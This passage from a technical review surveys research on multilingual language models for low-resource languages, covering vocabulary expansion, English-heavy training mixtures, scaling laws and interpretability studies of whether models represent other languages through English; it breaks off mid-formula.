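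Languages that the original model never supported have more to gain. Zheng (2026), in *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages*, added between 21,000 and 26,000 tokens to multilingual BERT for each of seven languages, including Maltese, Uyghur and Scottish Gaelic, and continued pretraining on text in that language. When the new tokens started with random vectors, the average F1 for labelling parts of speech rose from 21.1 to 53.6. Starting them from the vectors of similar English tokens, found with a bilingual dictionary, raised the average only to 54.2 and worsened results for Amharic and Sinhala, whose dictionaries had fewer than 1,000 pairs. For finding names in text, the averages were 22.6 for the original model, 41.0 with random vectors and 43.6 with the dictionary.

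The original model had no extra pretraining, so these figures don't separate the effect of the new tokens from that of the new text. In the similar Yorùbá experiment by Alabi and colleagues, most of the gain came from extra text. The vocabulary probably matters more for Amharic and Sinhala. Multilingual BERT scored 0 on names in both, most likely because its vocabulary barely covers their scripts.

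Another option is to replace the tokenizer entirely. Gren and Kurfalı (2026), in *Efficient Low-Resource Language Models Using Tokenizer Transfer*, did this with small models, each trained on a single language. They took a model trained on 100 megabytes of one language, replaced its tokenizer with one built for another language, and calculated the new tokens' starting vectors from those of the old tokens. They then fine-tuned the model on about 10 megabytes of the new language. The table gives medians over the 30 ordered pairs of six languages. The first score is perplexity adjusted for text length (lower is better), and the second is accuracy at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair.

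| Model | Perplexity score | Grammar accuracy | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on 10 MB of the new language | 1.771 | 0.793 | 4.57 |
| Trained on 100 MB of another language, then fine-tuned | 2.391 | 0.807 | 2.44 |
| The same, with a new tokenizer | 1.684 | 0.855 | 4.57 |

The new tokenizer made a large difference when a model was adapted to another language. The advantage over simply training on the 10 megabytes was much smaller in perplexity, though clearer in grammar. Models with a new tokenizer also lost more of their first language, and Gren and Kurfalı found that ordinary fine-tuning on a mix of the two was better for people who need both languages. English had little advantage as a starting point. For Scottish Gaelic, it was the best source with 1.642, but Turkish, the worst, was close at 1.650. All six languages use the Latin alphabet, so the method could work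 less well across scripts.

### Sharing tokens by meaning

Al Kautsar and Koto assign the same token to words with the same meaning in different languages, whereas ordinary tokenizers share tokens between words with the same spelling. They trained an English tokenizer with 30,522 entries and used Google Translate to translate the roughly two thirds that were whole words into 13 low-resource languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Twi. English "eat" and Hausa *ci* then have the same token number and the same embedding. Each language fills its remaining places with its own subwords, and a second vector indicates the language of the text. On average, 61% of a language's entries are aligned with those of other languages. Because all the languages reuse the same 30,522 embeddings, a language no longer loses vocabulary places to a larger one.

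The average fell from 1.89 tokens per word with a single shared tokenizer to 1.57, close to the 1.52 of tokenizers built for one language each. Tigrinya had the largest drop, from 2.61 to 1.83. In the finished models, average F1 over four tests of sentiment, hate speech and emotion rose modestly, from 62.2 to 63.2 with all the labelled data and from 30.3 to 31.5 with 1% of it. The two models used different learning rates in pretraining, which could account for some of the gap.

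In this design, English doesn't compete with other languages for vocabulary entries, but every language's word list is based on English. A Swahili word gets a shared entry only if it translates a single English word in the original tokenizer, so Swahili words for things that English describes in a phrase have to compete for the remaining entries.

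## Does a larger share of English hurt or help other languages?

Adding English to the training data does little measurable harm to other languages if the amount of text in those languages stays the same, but replacing a large part of their text with English does harm them. When a language has so little text that a model would otherwise train on it dozens of times, a mostly English mixture works best. These results come from small models, and few of the experiments involve languages with as little text as Yorùbá or Twi.

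The results reflect two opposite effects, competition and cross-lingual transfer. Languages compete because they share a model's fixed number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and an adjustment that improves predictions in English can worsen them in Swahili. Training also covers a limited number of tokens, so an English token can take the place of a Swahili one. Transfer happens because English and Swahili texts describe the same world and any two languages share some grammatical patterns, so part of what a model learns from English is useful in Swahili.

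### The curse of multilinguality

Conneau and colleagues (2020), who developed the multilingual model XLM-R, coined the term "curse of multilinguality". They found that if a model's size stays fixed, adding languages to its training data helps at first, especially for low-resource languages, but eventually makes results worse. Much of the follow-up work used very small models, some with 45 million parameters.

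*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) gives some direct evidence of limited capacity. It compares how well models identify which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence uses. Multilingual models did worse than single-language ones in both English and Spanish. They also split more words into several tokens, and their vectors were spread less evenly over the available directions. Measures like these accounted for the gap better than whether a model was multilingual, but this is a correlation in a limited set of models.

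The curse of multilinguality does not seem to be mathematically necessary. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity needed to represent languages well has to grow only with the logarithm of their number. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would then take no more extra capacity than going from 10 to 100. The same paper still reports a decline in practice, the size of which depends on the data, the computation and the evaluation method.

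### The same English share with two different budgets

The most direct test of how the share of English affects other languages is *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages from the mC4 web collection, with a sampling rule that gives small languages more than their natural share. They measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on held-out text, so lower is better.

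They varied the English share, counted in tokens, in two ways. In one set of runs, they kept the total at 100 billion tokens and varied English from 0% to 100%. In the other, they kept the non-English text at about 90 billion tokens and added English to it. The table shows the resulting training data.

| Design | English share | English tokens | Non-English tokens | Swahili tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
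| Fixed total | 0% | 0 | 100 billion | 1,119 million |
| Fixed total | 40% | 40 billion | 60 billion | 672 million |
| Fixed total | 80% | 80 billion | 20 billion | 224 million |
| Fixed non-English text | 20% | 22 billion | 90 billion | 1,005 million |
| Fixed non-English text | 60% | 134 billion | 90 billion | 1,005 million |

When the total amount of training text was fixed, replacing non-English text with English left the average loss in the other languages stable up to about 40% English, after which the loss rose. When the amount of non-English text was fixed, adding English did no visible harm up to 60%, the highest share in that set of runs. Both model sizes showed the same pattern.

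The design with a fixed total suits a team that has a set amount of computation and must decide how to use it. The design with fixed non-English text suits a team that already uses all the non-English text it wants and is considering adding more English. At 50% English, the models in the first design were trained on 50 billion non-English tokens and those in the second on 88 billion, and only the first design showed harm. The English share alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do in other languages, and the number of tokens in those languages matters more.

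A weakness of the second design is that adding English also lengthened training. The run with 60% English covered twice as many tokens as the run with 20%, and the extra training may have made up for some interference. Average loss in the other languages hardly changed as English grew from 22 billion tokens to 134 billion, so transfer and competition either roughly cancelled out or were both small. Some real corpora also have a larger share of English than any of these runs. English made up 67% of the tokens in MrBERT's training corpus, and only 8% of the tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 models were non-English.

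Foroutan and colleagues also ran the models on tests of reading comprehension, common sense and exam questions. Scores in the other languages did not fall, even at the English shares where loss in those languages had risen.

### English or Russian as the main language

If transfer were strongest between related languages, Russian should help Ukrainian more than English does. Foroutan and colleagues tested this with 1.1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of text. They studied a group of mostly Slavic languages and a group written in Cyrillic, which included Kazakh, Kyrgyz and Tajik. The dominant language was English, Russian or an equal mix of the two.

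English and Russian worked about equally well up to a share of 50%. From 60% upward, when the other languages had little text left, Russian was slightly better. A mixture of English and Russian gave the lowest loss. Foroutan and colleagues attribute this to the breadth of English text and the closeness of Russian.

The smaller languages may have done better with two dominant languages partly because they had more text. When only English was dominant, Russian was still in the data as one of the ordinary languages, and vice versa. When both were dominant, neither took a share of the remaining data. At a combined share of 40%, Belarusian had 2.88 billion tokens in the mixed runs, compared with 2.24 billion when English dominated and 2.02 billion when Russian did. By the same reasoning, Russian's small advantage at high shares is a little more impressive than it looks, because the smaller languages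 had about 10% less text in those runs than in the English ones.

The order in which languages were introduced made little difference. Some 3-billion-parameter models trained on all the languages from the start. Others trained first on English alone, on English followed by Arabic, Chinese and Russian, or on those four together, and later on the remaining languages. Whenever new languages were added, loss in the earlier ones rose temporarily. By the end of training, all the schedules had reached about the same loss in the remaining languages. Models did better in English when it came first, but those runs also contained more English.

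### From 25 to 400 languages

Foroutan and colleagues also tested the curse of multilinguality by keeping English at 40% of 100 billion tokens and dividing the rest among 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 languages from *FineWeb2*. They compared sampling in proportion to the available text with the rule that favours small languages. As the number of languages grew from 25 to 400, English loss stayed at 2.678 under proportional sampling and rose from 2.675 to 2.707 under the other rule. Average loss in the other languages was also stable under proportional sampling, but rose by up to about 0.1 under the other rule, or roughly 10% higher perplexity.

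They conclude that the curse comes more from limited capacity and poor data than from the number of languages. Part of the stability, though, arises because adding small languages under proportional sampling hardly changed the training data. The 25 largest languages had about 55 billion of the 60 billion non-English tokens whether the model covered 50 languages or 400. In the run with 400, the 200 smallest languages shared only about 10 million tokens, an average of some 50,000 each. The rule that favours small languages gave those 200 about 7.6 billion tokens and reduced the top 25 to 22 billion.

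When the researchers held the earlier languages' text constant while adding new ones, loss rose less under that rule, so some of the harm came from taking text away from the larger languages. Foroutan and colleagues attribute much of the rest to noise in the text of the smallest languages. They did not measure this, but it is plausible because much of such text is in the wrong language.

Transfer also works in the other direction, from other languages to English. In another set of runs, 3-billion-parameter models trained on 1,834 languages, not including English, predicted English better when more of their text came from the 25 largest languages. Foroutan and colleagues point to relatives of English such as German and French as a cause. Another likely cause is the English in menus and quotations on web pages in those languages, but their experiment could not separate out its effect.

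### Identical copies of English

Real languages differ in grammar, vocabulary, script and data quality, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of each language's share of the training data. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) removed these differences by training on copies of English with separate tokens, as *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* later did. They randomly assigned each stretch of text to one of the copies.

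Their main models had 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and trained on 1.2 billion tokens of English books. To compare models, the researchers defined

token efficiency = tokens a single-language model needs to reach the same perplexity / tokens of that language in the mixture

A token efficiency above 1 means that the other language's text helped, and a value below 1 means that it hurt. For example, the copy with 10% of the data in the 90/10 mixture has 120 million tokens, and the model reached a perplexity of 32.8 on that copy. A model trained on only that much English reached 48.4. It would need about 250 million tokens to reach 32.8, so the token efficiency is 2.08.

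| Mixture | Perplexity of the most common copy | Perplexity of a rarer copy | Token efficiency of the most common copy | Token efficiency of a rarer copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, 50/50 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Two copies, 90/10 | 22.5 | 32.8 | 1.00 | 2.08 |
| Ten copies, 10% each | 35.5 | 35.7 | 1.69 | 1.67 |
| Ten copies, one with 50% | 24.6 | 33.4 | 1.15 | 3.56 |

In the 50/50 mixture, the model did slightly worse on each copy than a model trained on that half alone, which had a perplexity of 25.3. It failed to use the other half, even though it was the same language. In the 90/10 mixture, the model did much better on the rarer copy than a model trained on the same amount of that copy alone, and no worse on the common copy.

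The ten-copy runs are the closest to a real multilingual model. When one copy had half of the data, each of the other nine had only about 67 million tokens, compared with 120 million in the equal mixture. Their perplexity was still lower, at 33.4 instead of about 35.7, so the dominant language helped them more than the lost text hurt them.

A possible reason is that models trained on unequal mixtures represent the two copies more similarly. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a token and its counterpart in the other copy was 0.02 in the 50/50 mixture and 0.28 in the 90/10 mixture. Schäfer and colleagues also compared the adjustments that the same sentence would cause in the model when written in each copy. The similarity of these adjustments rose from 0.07 in the 50/50 mixture to 0.53 in the 90/10 mixture, so learning from one copy was much more likely to improve the other.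 Models trained on unequal mixtures also did better on language-understanding tasks in one copy after being fine-tuned on those tasks only in the other.

The effect grew with longer training and in a larger model of about 300 million parameters. After 4.8 billion tokens, the 90/10 mixture was better than 50/50 in both copies, even though the rarer copy had only a fifth as much text as under 50/50. The researchers also kept the overall split at 50/50 but trained on 90/10 for the first half and 10/90 for the second. With 2.4 billion tokens, this lowered perplexity from 23.3 for both copies to 22.8 and 20.4.

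### English and French

When Schäfer and colleagues repeated the experiment with English and French, the rarer language still gained, but much less. At 90% English and 10% French, the token efficiency of French was 1.05 with separate vocabularies and 1.27 when the two languages shared the tokens they had in common. At 50/50, it was below 1 for both languages, whether or not they shared tokens.

Several results make it doubtful that the imbalance itself caused the gain. The models' internal vectors for translated sentences were no more similar in unequal mixtures than in equal ones, and the adjustments from the two languages hardly differed either. Longer training had the opposite effect from the one in the cloned languages, and the token efficiency of French in the 90/10 mixture fell below 1. Switching from 90/10 to 10/90 also failed, giving perplexities with shared tokens of 28.9 in English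 and 19.3 in French, worse than the 26.0 and 19.0 from a constant equal mixture. Only the larger model's results supported a benefit from imbalance, with almost twice the token efficiency for the rarer language.

Another explanation for the gain is that a model trained on very little French does so badly that even weak transfer helps as much as many more French tokens would. A rare language would then gain more from English than a common one, even if the imbalance did not make the model any better at transfer. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that their small models may have relied on surface features, which are shared between copies of English but not between English and French. Larger models might learn more of what real languages have in common, but the study tested none above about 340 million parameters.

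### When a language's text runs out

When Foroutan and colleagues kept the total amount of training text fixed, the alternative to more English was text in 29 other languages. For a team building a model for one low-resource language, the alternative is often to repeat the same text. This is worse, because a model trained on it too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text.

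*Mix, Don't Tune* (Jeha, Sedova et al., 2026) used Arabic as a stand-in for a low-resource language, limiting it to 200 million distinct tokens. It compared models trained on those tokens up to 100 times with models that also trained on fresh English. The last two columns of the results table show how many times as much Arabic an Arabic-only model would need to match the mixed one, on loss and on a set of science questions.

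| Parameters | Best Arabic share | Reduction in Arabic loss from adding English | Worth in Arabic text, by loss | Worth in Arabic text, by questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 100% | none | none | none |
| 380 million | 33% | 5.7% | 2.1 times | 2.0 times |
| 600 million | 14% | 8.7% | 2.6 times | 3.1 times |
| 1.43 billion | 10% | 12.9% | 3.2 times | 8.1 times |

For the largest model, the best mixture was 90% English. The smallest model could train repeatedly on the same Arabic text without memorising too much, and gained nothing from English. Real Arabic text still lowered the loss more than English did, and models with 600 million parameters or more did better on 500 million tokens of Arabic alone than on 200 million Arabic tokens mixed with English.

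On the science questions, where chance is 25%, the best Arabic-only model with 1.43 billion parameters scored 33.6% and the best mixed model 41.4%. Jeha and colleagues suggest that English reduces memorisation, which lowers the loss, and supplies facts that 200 million tokens of Arabic lack, which mainly affects the question scores. The questions were machine-translated from English, so they measure science knowledge more than anything specific to Arabic.

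Adding English also took far more computation. The largest mixed models trained on up to 97 billion tokens, while the Arabic-only models trained on at most 20 billion. Jeha and colleagues assume that the team training the model has ample computing power and lacks only text.

A companion study by Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, looked for a rule that predicts the best share. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training text. They trained more than 2,000 models, mostly on English with a limited amount of German, and found that the key quantity is how often the model reads the scarce text:

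repetitions = share of scarce text × total training tokens / distinct tokens of scarce text

With 50 million tokens of German, the best German share was 9.5% for a model of 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one of 539 million. The larger model trained on about five times as many tokens in total, so both models made roughly 20 passes over the German text. Earlier research suggested a limit of about four passes when a model trains on nothing else, but with English in the mixture, models tolerated 15 to 20.

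The formula gives each further reading less weight. If D is the number of distinct tokens and r the number of readings, the scarce text is worth

D × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

tokens of new text, where r₁ is a constant that the researchers fit to the data. If r₁ were 10, twenty readings would be worth about 9.5 texts of the same length, and no number of readings could be worth more than 11. The English tokens count separately and never run out, so the model keeps learning. A penalty grows with the share of scarce text.

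The rule is useful but rough. In the median case, following its recommended share wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best share, while the best of three older formulas wasted 31%. Runs with French and Swahili reportedly gave consistent results.

### Scaling laws for many languages

When a model is trained on many languages, the best share of English depends on what the builder wants to improve. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 243 million parameters on 100 billion tokens in ten languages and compared ways of dividing the text among the languages.

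| Mixture | English share | Average loss over the ten languages |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by their formula | 26.0% | 2.41 |
| Equal shares | 10.0% | 2.44 |
| Common Crawl proportions | 61.4% | 2.55 |
| FineWeb proportions | 80.6% | 2.71 |

The gap between the first row and the last corresponds to about 35% higher perplexity. Yet on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text, the best mixture for five languages was 95.7% English. Training on it gave an average score of 35.6%, compared with 34.3% for equal shares and 25% for guessing. The differences are small, and the average includes English, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

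The same split between loss and test scores appears in the work of Foroutan and Jeha and their colleagues. A likely reason is that loss depends on everything in a text, including spelling, word endings and idiom, while the tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning that a model can learn from English. A team that chooses its mixture by test scores would therefore use more English than one that chooses by loss, and its model could answer questions well but be worse at predicting text in the language.

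Cao and colleagues' formula also allows some languages to help a given language more than others. To estimate how much Japanese helps Chinese, for instance, they use the Shapley value, which averages the drop in Chinese loss from adding Japanese to every possible combination of the other languages. In two of their runs, Chinese made up half of the data. One run had 49.5% Spanish and 0.5% Japanese, and the other had the reverse. Chinese improved much more in the run with more Japanese. The three languages belong to different families, but Chinese and Japanese share many written words.

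The largest study of this kind is by Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*. They ran 774 experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and estimated how much each of 38 languages helps each of the others. Their score compares a single-language model with a model trained half on that language and half on another:

transfer score = 2 − (tokens the two-language model needs / tokens the single-language model needs)

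The single-language model reaches the target loss after 42 billion tokens, and the two-language model has to reach the same loss. If it needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, the score is 0, meaning the other language neither helped nor hurt. The score is 0.5 if it needs only 63 billion and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion. The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training data.

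English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the published chart, followed by French (16), Spanish (13) and Hebrew (11). Sharing a script mattered more than belonging to the same family, which fits the evidence that shared tokens help transfer. The benefit was often one-sided, and English gained less from other languages than they gained from it. English also trained less efficiently in multilingual models than alone.

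Longpre and colleagues also measured the curse of multilinguality, using an equal share for every language. With K languages, N parameters and D tokens per language, their fitted formula is

loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

where L∞, A, B, α and β are constants. Competition for capacity is in the middle term, which grows with the number of languages. Transfer is in the last term, which shrinks. Four times as many languages make the middle term about 16% larger and the last term about 5% smaller. To keep the loss unchanged, a developer would need a model with 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, which is 32% fewer tokens per language.

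Multiplying the two increases gives about 3.8 times as much computation. Training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would take 4 times as much, so sharing one model saves little computation. The reduction in text per language matters more for low-resource languages, because they have little text.

These laws explain average behaviour better than individual results. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) trained small models on English, Dutch and Chinese and found that a language's own share of the data accounted for only about half of the variation in its scores before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, that share accounted for 37% in English and Dutch and 14% in Chinese.

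### What the averages hide about the smallest languages

Foroutan and colleagues report a weighted average loss over the non-English languages, which can hide large changes in a small language. Haitian Creole, the smallest of the 30, had about 0.7% of the non-English tokens at 40% English. If the weights follow the token counts, a rise of 0.5 in its loss, which is a 65% increase in perplexity, would raise the average by only 0.003. A stable average is therefore good evidence that loss was stable for German or Russian, but weak evidence that it was for Haitian Creole.

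Haitian Creole also had far more text in these runs than many low-resource languages have. It had 412 million tokens when the training mix was 40% English, while AfriqueLLM's developers had only 10.6 million tokens of Twi available. The runs with up to 400 languages included languages with much less text, but the reported averages cover only groups drawn from the 200 largest, so they don't show how well the models learned the other 200.

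The scaling laws have a similar gap. Cao and colleagues drew 50 random mixtures to check their formula and excluded those in which any language had 1.5 billion tokens or fewer, because training became unstable. They note that Basque and Armenian have enough text to pass this threshold, but Irish, with 638 million tokens in MrBERT's corpus, would not. Longpre and colleagues found that adding text in any other language they considered made training less efficient for Urdu and Pashto (negative transfer). Their target of 42 billion tokens also required repeating the smaller languages' text many times, and the curves for Hindi and Swahili show diminishing returns from repetition.

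Using a language with plenty of text as a stand-in for a low-resource one avoids some of these problems but creates others. Sedova and colleagues' smallest German sample has 50 million tokens, about five times as many as the Twi text. It is also a random sample from a large, varied collection, and German is closely related to English. A real low-resource corpus of that size may be mostly scripture or partly in the wrong language, and the model has to learn from the corpus's errors too. Their Swahili runs are closer to the low-resource case because Swahili is unrelated to English, but Swahili also has a fairly large web collection.

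## Does English shape how a model represents and writes a low-resource language?

Models trained mostly on English lean towards it internally, and some switch to English when they should be writing another language. The switching seems to come mainly from too little training text in the other language, since one model nearly stopped doing it after further training on a mixture that was still at least half English. The effect of one language's grammar on another depends heavily on how similar the two are. Most studies of models' internal workings cover languages with plenty of text, so they are only indirect evidence about Yorùbá or Twi.

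### Measuring alignment with English

Sentence retrieval is one way to measure cross-lingual alignment. Researchers take pairs of sentences that are translations of each other and compute a vector for each sentence from the model's internal vectors. They then check whether each sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language is its translation. The share of correct matches is called precision at 1 (P@1). The table shows made-up cosine similarities for three Swahili sentences and their English translations, with the translation pairs on the diagonal.

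| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Swahili 2 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Swahili 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

From Swahili to English, sentences 1 and 3 are closest to their translations, but Swahili 2 is closer to English 1 than to English 2, so P@1 is 2/3. From English to Swahili, P@1 is also 2/3, because English 3 is closer to Swahili 1 than to Swahili 3.

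Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, combine the two directions. A pair counts only if its similarity is the highest in both its row and its column:

MEXA score = pairs that are highest in both row and column / all pairs

Only the first pair in the table passes, so the score is 1/3. Kargaran and colleagues calculate the score at every layer of a model and usually average over the layers. With 100 sentences, a pair would pass by chance about once in 199 tries.

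MEXA avoids a weakness of raw cosine similarity. A model may give all sentences in some languages similar vectors, whatever they mean. In Google's Gemma 1, the average similarity of translations correlated at 0.92 across languages with that of unrelated sentences. Raw similarity correlated at 0.77 with a language's score on a reading test, while MEXA correlated at 0.93. Across nine models and two sets of translated sentences, MEXA's correlation with test scores averaged 0.90.

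These correlations don't prove that alignment causes good results, because a language with more training text probably does better on both measures. Comparing two models with similar English scores is more suggestive, though the models also differ in many other ways. Gemma 1 and Mistral 0.3 both scored about 84% on the reading test in English, but Gemma 1 had the higher alignment score (0.38 against 0.26) and did better in the other languages (56% against 45%). The very low-resource languages had the lowest alignment scores, and their vectors stayed in separate clusters even in the middle layers, where those of other languages mixed.

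A high score may mean that the model has learned what the sentences in both languages say, or that it has learned to treat the other language as a version of English. Indonesian, for example, has two words for "we": *kita* includes the person addressed and *kami* does not. A model that gave both words the vector of English "we" would lose the distinction, yet it would still match almost every sentence to its translation, because the test sentences are about different topics. Schäfer and colleagues' experiments used copies of English with the same meanings, so more similar embeddings could not hide such a loss. Kargaran and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers can differ across languages, and recommend separate tests for each language and culture.

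### What the middle layers predict

A language model passes each token's vector through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Because the vectors have the same length in every layer, researchers can also apply this step to a middle layer's vector to see what that layer would predict, a technique called the logit lens.

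Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, estimated the probability of possible next words at each layer of Llama-2, a 2023 family of models from Meta whose training text was 89.7% English. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and ended with *fleur* ("flower"), which the model had to translate into Chinese. In the largest model, neither the Chinese word nor English "flower" had a noticeable probability in the first 40 of its 80 layers. From layer 41 to layer 70 the English word was more likely, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word overtook it in the last ten layers. The same pattern appeared when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

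Wendler and colleagues proposed that the model works with abstract concepts whose vectors happen to lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They did not conclude that it translates into English and then out of it, as the results might suggest, because the logit lens captures only the part of a vector that affects the next token, and that part was small in the middle layers.

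The detour through English also seemed to depend on the vocabulary. When the model had to repeat a word, the Chinese word became likely as early as its English equivalent, but in German, French and Russian the English word became likely first. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. If whole-word tokens shorten the detour, it should be longer for low-resource languages, because tokenizers tend to split their words.

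*Language Defaults Before Content* (late 2026) applies the logit lens to a model translating from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, one of the six smallest languages in MrBERT's corpus. The combined probability of English function words (words like "the") rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. For Russian, the probability of Cyrillic characters stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23 and reached 0.97 at layer 33. The paper concludes that the middle layers start by defaulting to English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script. However, some of the English probability may come from the prompt, because the source language was English.

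Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, argue that how much English researchers find depends on how they look for it. They applied three methods to the same internal vectors, in up to 12 models and 27 languages:

- The logit lens applies the final step directly to a middle layer.
- The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to turn its vectors into something like the last layer's.
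- A statistical model of each language's typical vectors estimates which language a new vector most resembles, without using the output vocabulary.

On exam questions in languages other than English, the logit lens gave much more probability to English than the other methods did. Those methods mostly favoured the language of the question. The gap was largest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1.

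None of the three methods is neutral. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it learns to reproduce the final output, so it could hide a real English phase. The third method might not separate a language from its script or from how the tokenizer splits it. But the results weaken any claim that rests on the logit lens alone. English was also less prominent in more multilingual models. In translation between two other languages, it competed strongly in Llama-2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) also cites work that found representations of concepts in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that were not tied to any one language.

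Models do not start from English in every task. In *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025), models answered questions by citing one of several documents, and the logit lens did not show them preferring English documents in early layers and then switching to the right one. But the answer was a single digit, so this test shows which documents the models favour and very little about the language of their internal vectors.

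*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) examined word translation and found that the correct concept often appeared in a model's middle layers in a language other than the target. It attributes much of the weakness of multilingual output to the model's failure to then express the concept in the target language. If so, a model could work out the answer to a question in a low-resource language such as Yorùbá but lack the words to give it.

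### Agents that translate into English

Agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, sometimes translate a task into English as a visible step. Researchers can remove that step, which is much harder to do when the translation happens inside a model. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) removed the translation tool from four models. In runs of matching length, the agents' actions in different languages agreed less without the tool. This effect was clear in the three models that translated most and absent in the one that translated least. Before run length was matched, removing the tool had seemed to make all four models more consistent across languages.

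Greater agreement is useful if the English version is right. But it could also mean that an agent makes the same mistake in every language, for example by dropping a distinction that the English translation lacks. The researchers also told agents to reason in the task's language, but the agents did so less than 1% of the time.

### A shared space without English

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether languages share internal representations only because English dominates the training data. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the English share from 90% to 20% of the tokens. They also trained one model without English. All the models used tokenizers trained on equal amounts of each language, so the vocabulary did not favour English.

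The researchers broke the models' internal activity into features, which are patterns that become active for certain inputs. They scored each feature by how evenly it was active across the five languages:

score = −Σ p log p / log 5

Here p is the share of the feature's activity in each language. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one active equally in two scores 0.43, and one active equally in all five scores 1.

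In the 12-layer models, the scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end, regardless of how much of the training data was English. The model trained without English followed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Languages can therefore share representations without a dominant language to connect them. But the score doesn't show whether a shared feature follows English distinctions, because it is based only on which languages the feature is active in. Harrasse and colleagues accept that models trained mostly on English may still align more closely with it.

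They also looked for reasons models do worse in languages other than English despite the shared middle layers. They found weaker features in the late layers, which produce the output in a particular language, and weaker groups of features in the middle layers. Tokenizers were another cause. Even a balanced tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, and much of the computation in the first three layers went into reassembling them. Fine-tuning strengthened the weak features.

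The study shows that sharing without English is possible, although the four-layer models did not show the same rise and fall. Because all five languages have plenty of text online, the study can't show how well a language with 10 million tokens would share with the others.

### How one language's grammar affects another's

Linguists use the term crosslinguistic influence for the effect of one of a bilingual person's languages on the other. Issam and colleagues built their filter for mixed sentences to study this effect in models. They trained small models on 15 first languages, each paired with English as the second language.

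Every model trained for 64,000 steps, with English added to the first language's training data at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 steps. Adding English later made the first language more dominant and left less time to train on English. The test used 67,000 pairs of English sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model got a pair right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

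Issam and colleagues compared each bilingual model with an English-only one that had the same tokenizer. They measured positive transfer, the share of pairs that only the bilingual model gets right, separately from negative transfer, the share that only the English-only model gets right. For example, if the English-only model gets 770 of 1,000 pairs right, and the bilingual model gets 40 of the other 230 right but misses 60 of the 770, positive transfer is 4% and negative transfer is 6%, but accuracy falls by only 2 points.

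The amount of harm depended on how much the first language's grammar differed from English grammar, especially when English was introduced late. When both languages were present from the start, the rank correlation between grammatical distance and negative transfer had a magnitude of 0.37 and was not statistically significant. When English started at step 48,000, the magnitude was 0.74. The English-only models had at least twice as much English training as the bilingual ones, so some of the measured negative transfer probably comes from less English training. That can't explain the differences between first languages, because all the bilingual models on the same schedule had the same amount of English.

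The researchers then placed a first-language translation of the grammatical sentence before each English pair. Psychologists use this technique, called priming, to see whether a structure in one language affects a person's use of another. In the later layers, German, French and Spanish translations increasingly helped the models choose the right English sentence, while Japanese, Korean and Thai translations increasingly hurt. Unrelated sentences helped less than translations, even when they came from the same grammatical category. Scrambling the translation roughly doubled the added harm compared with an unrelated sentence. Writing seven of the languages in Latin letters instead of their own script increased transfer, mostly the helpful kind.

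Most of these experiments measured how other languages affect English, whereas a low-resource language is usually the one affected by English. Issam and colleagues did test English sentences as primes for ten other languages. English affected them too, but less than they affected English, and making English the dominant language did not significantly increase the harm. This comparison covered only subject-verb agreement, used a different test set for the other languages, and included only languages with plenty of text. The pattern in the main experiments would suggest more interference for languages whose grammar differs greatly from English, but these experiments don't establish it for a language with little data.

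### Hub languages and training frequency

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested whether models use the same internal mechanism for a grammatical rule in different languages. They searched for a single direction in a model's internal vectors that controls, for example, whether a verb is singular or plural. Then they changed a vector only along that direction:

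new vector = b + (s · a − b · a) × a

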